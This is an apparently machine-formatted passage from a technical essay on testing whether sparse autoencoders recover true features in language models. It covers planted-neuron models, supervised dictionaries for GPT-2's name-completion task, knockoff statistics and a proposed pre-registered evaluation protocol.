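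In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories, with parts that are known by design. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output on any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors in 256 dimensions, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. The neurons also scored 0.866 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well.

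The team then trained a TopK autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer and gave both the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. The autoencoder explained about 96% of the variance, but its directions had an MMCS of only 0.465 with the true ones. Random directions in a space of this size would score about 0.24. The transcoder reached 0.709, perhaps because it receives the MLP's input, and that input determines which neurons are active. The ranking was the same for other sparsity levels and for two other designs.

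Good reconstruction without good recovery therefore occurs in a trained language model as well as in toy data. The model is still a favourable case, since it is tiny and its designers forced it to be sparse. Treating single neurons as the right units is also an assumption, although the team has some evidence for it. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve at least 95% of the model's probability for its next token, with a median of 12 neurons.

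### A supervised dictionary for one task

Researchers can still find a reference on an ordinary language model for a task they understand well. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses the name-completion task that Cunningham and colleagues had used on Pythia. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behavior to attention heads that detect the repeated name and others that then copy the remaining one.

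Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient, the repeated name and the order of the names. The team computed a vector for every value of each attribute by averaging. For a recipient called Mary, it is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

The overall average plus three such vectors approximates any activation on the task. To change the recipient from Mary to Alice, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Alice's. The team compared these edits with copying in the activation from a sentence that contained the other name. The two methods gave the same next word more than 80% of the time, excluding edits to the repeated name, where the comparison was not very informative.

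These supervised dictionaries provide a standard for sparse autoencoders. One test asks whether a reconstruction is sufficient for the task. Another asks whether it is necessary, by keeping only what the autoencoder missed:

$$x \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[x] + (x - \hat x)$$

If the model can still do the task, the relevant information was in the error. In another test, the experimenter swaps a few latents and measures how often the edit succeeds. The latents don't have to match the three attributes, but the test limits how much of the activation may change. Without that limit, a dictionary with a latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, could pass trivially, because swapping one latent for another would replace everything at once.

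In 2024, autoencoders with an L1 penalty fell short of the supervised dictionaries, even when trained only on sentences from the task. Those trained on ordinary web text often had a clear effect only when at least 32 latents were changed. Autoencoders with frozen random directions did much worse than ordinary ones when both were trained on the task, but about as well as ordinary ones trained on web text.

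The 2025 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations* reports more favourable results. Newer sparse autoencoder designs, especially TopK, came close to the supervised dictionaries while changing only two latents. This is good evidence that a sparse autoencoder can find parts that control a real computation. But those autoencoders were trained on the task's own sentences, and most people use dictionaries trained on general text.

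The team also found a failure on GPT-2 and then reproduced it in a toy model. At one attention head, the recipient's name and the repeated name affect the answer by a similar amount, but the recipients' vectors are slightly longer. Autoencoders found latents for many recipients but few repeated names. When the team shortened the recipients' vectors, more latents for the repeated names appeared. An autoencoder can therefore miss a part that matters because another part's vector is slightly longer.

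### What knockoff tests can certify

In a dictionary of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method that limits the share of such false discoveries.

The method creates an artificial partner, called a knockoff, for every latent. Knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real latents do, but they carry no information about the label beyond what the real latents already contain. A classifier then trains on both sets together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives the knockoff, the score is

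$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A latent with no information of its own is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The method picks the lowest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

and the expected share of false discoveries is then at most $q$.

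Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of a Pythia-70M dictionary on film reviews labelled positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had equally large negative scores, and that on average no more than about 13 of the 129 selections should be false.

The guarantee depends on the knockoffs imitating the latents properly. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, though real latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. He also used a single random seed. His conclusion that the other 75% of latents are noise doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but doesn't measure how many real associations it misses.

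Even a perfect knockoff test would show only that a latent carries information about the label that the other tested latents lack, not that the model uses that information. For example, a latent for the word "terrible" in an untrained network could pass. Knockoffs are most useful as a filter before more demanding tests, so that researchers don't run interventions on latents that correlate with the label only by chance.

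### A protocol that could fail

Sharkey and colleagues chose their diagnostics beforehand, which was the right idea, but then changed both sides of the comparison. A stricter protocol would fix more in advance:

1. Tune the method on toy data, then freeze the settings. They have to be rules, such as a number of latents per dimension and of training tokens per latent, because models differ in width.
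2. Write down predictions for language models, including how many latents will recur across seeds and how large their effects will be.
3. Apply the method unchanged to a model with planted neurons, then to a family of ordinary models of increasing size, such as the Gemma 3 models that Gemma Scope 2 covers.
4. At every size, run several seeds and the same controls: a frozen decoder, an untrained network and data without features.
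5. Publish the result that would count as failure before training on the first language model.

A common scale makes the sizes comparable. If $s$ is a score, the margin

$$m = \frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{control}}}$$

is 0 for a method no better than the control and 1 for one that matches a supervised reference. The best chess dictionaries have a margin of 0.43 for coverage and 0.87 for board reconstruction. The choice of control can change the verdict. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the editing margin is slightly negative against the soft-frozen decoder and clearly positive against the fully frozen one, which is why the control must be fixed beforehand too.

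The main test should intervene on randomly drawn latents, at strengths that occur naturally. For each latent, someone predicts from its label which words will become less likely when it is removed. With 100 latents from the trained dictionary and 100 from the control, success rates of 60% and 40% would differ by nearly three standard errors. Failure might mean a margin below one half at the largest size, or one that shrinks at every step. These thresholds are arbitrary, but publishing them makes them much harder to adjust.

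Larger models may need different settings, but a method that has to be retuned on each model needs a ground truth to tune against, and we have none for a language model. A more serious worry is that the method might fail only because it was undertrained. The protocol could allow one remedy named in advance, such as four times as much data, and count the failure if the method still fails after that.

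### If there are no unique features

The deeper objection is that language models may have no single set of true features for a method to recover. Cunningham and colleagues saw a hint of this in their smooth curve of error against sparsity. Even toy data can have this problem, as with the features that shared a plane. If two features fill a plane evenly, a decoder can read both values, but nothing in the activations identifies the experimenter's axes.

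Parts of the protocol, notably the check that directions agree across seeds, assume a unique answer, but the intervention tests do not. Makelov and colleagues designed theirs on the premise that several good solutions may exist. For example, when they described the sentences about Mary and John with a second, more flexible set of attributes, the resulting vectors approximated the original ones after something like a change of variables.

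One way to compare dictionaries that disagree about directions is to describe the same change to an activation in each dictionary and compare the outputs that the descriptions predict. If the predictions agree, the dictionaries describe the same effect in different coordinates. If they conflict, at least one dictionary is wrong about the model, whether or not either is unique.

Transfer could then mean that, as on toy models, a method yields short descriptions that predict the effects of new interventions better than random controls do, for a stated range of texts and within a stated tolerance. This is a weaker claim than finding the model's features, because it does not establish how many there are or list them all. An auditor could still use the necessity test to check whether deceptive behaviour survives when only the dictionary's error remains, but could not check whether the dictionary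 contains the deception feature.

A method that fails to recover known parts has not necessarily found an equally good alternative. In the Sparse Transformer, the true vectors reproduce the MLP's output exactly with at most eight active at a time. The autoencoder also used eight, but it found different directions and left about 4% of the variance unexplained, so its description was worse than the true one at the same length.
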